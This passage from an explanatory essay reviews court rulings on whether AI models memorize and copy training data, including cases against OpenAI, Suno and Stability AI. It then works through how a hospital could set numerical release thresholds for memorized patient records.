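MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that the evidence was that ChatGPT had produced the lyrics almost word for word without internet access. This ruled out retrieval from the web. The court also reasoned that the texts were too long and complex, and the overlap too great, for coincidence, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. This reasoning works as an informal control for a song lyric, but it would be much weaker for a phone number, which is short and may be partly predictable.

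Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the court for inferring the contents of the model's weights from evidence about its outputs alone. Most memorization tests rely on the same inference. It is reasonable when the text is long and the prompt doesn't supply it, but it doesn't show where or in what form the model stores the information.

Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining still covers training that doesn't lead to memorization. Whether the exception applies may therefore depend on whether the model memorized the work.

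The same court applied this reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno, and held Suno liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same. The court had ruled out chance and steering, so it accepted a single matching output per work as sufficient.

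The court was right that repetition doesn't change the probabilities, but it gives a rare answer more chances to appear, whether it is a memorized melody or a lucky match. A report therefore needs to state the number of tries.

A London court reached a different conclusion in November 2025. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" under UK law. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model doesn't store the works in question and that its weights are the product of learned patterns (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty also argued that an article can infringe even if it no longer contains a copy. The judge answered that it must have contained one at some point, and that the weights never had, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

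The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court considered outputs that closely matched particular lyrics and applied a rule that covers reproduction in any form. The London court was deciding whether a whole model counted as an infringing article. Its description of the weights fits most of Stable Diffusion's training images, but not the roughly 100 that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered from an early version.

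Both decisions are under appeal. OpenAI's case is pending at Munich's higher regional court. In London, the judge let Getty appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the 2026 hearing at the Court of Appeal.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question soon. The Munich court had pointed to a Hungarian case, Like Company v Google, as one that could clarify the law. On November 3, 2026, the Court of Justice's adviser recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), is that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, but called some of his views provisional. The Court of Justice doesn't have to follow his advice.

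In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome the most likely under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Both worked on the study of memorized books described earlier, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

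By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain the first Harry Potter novel, which it reproduced almost in full, but not *Sandman Slim*. A passage that takes thousands of tries to reproduce could count as a copy in a Munich court but not in a US court, which is another reason to report how many tries each success took.

### Setting a release threshold

The developer has to choose a numerical limit, because "insignificant", "appropriate and proportionate" and "straightforward" don't specify one. It should do so before seeing the results, since almost any result can look acceptable afterward.

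Setting a separate limit for each type of restored material keeps the hospital from offsetting restored medical records with fewer restored logos. Suppose it instead counted 1 point for each restored clinic logo and 100 for each restored medical record, and released the model if the total was low enough. A model that restored 1,000 logos and 10 records would score 2,000 points, and eliminating the restored logos would halve that score without protecting any patients. With separate limits, the hospital could tolerate hundreds of restored logos, which are public anyway, and still refuse to release a model that restores one psychiatric record.

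The limit for serious harms should be a number of people, not a percentage. Suppose 800 patients have letters from the two sensitive clinics. The invented report's excess of 4.5 ± 3.2 points then means that the model has memorized the phone numbers of roughly 10 to 60 of them, so it fails if the hospital's limit is one patient.

A sample may also be too small to show that a model passes. If the tester samples n letters from a large collection and the model restores none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 800 would take about 2,400 letters, but the hospital has only 800, so it should test them all.

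Even then, a limit of zero restorations would be too strict. The model restored 0.5% of the held-out letters in this group, so we would expect it to guess about four of the 800 numbers without having memorized any. Staff should still examine each success, because the patient needs protection whether the model memorized the number or inferred it from the letter. If several control models also restore the number, the letter probably contains enough clues to infer it, and the hospital should redact more of the letter. If only the tested model restores it, and the letter holds no clues, the hospital should treat it as a leak and fix the model.

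The number of tries also limits what the test can find. If the model has a 0.1% chance per try of giving a patient's number, a test with 100 tries has about a 10% chance of catching it. A hospital with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance directly for every letter and compare it with a control model's. Suppose the control gives the right number a 1 in 10 million chance and the tested model gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. Training on the letter has probably made the number about 10,000 times as likely, even though the model would usually pass the 100-try test.

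A limit on this ratio resembles the limit in differential privacy, but it covers only the letters and prompts that the hospital tested. The limit should be stricter if the hospital plans to release the model's weights, because it can shut down a chatbot when someone finds a leak but can't take back weights that others have downloaded.
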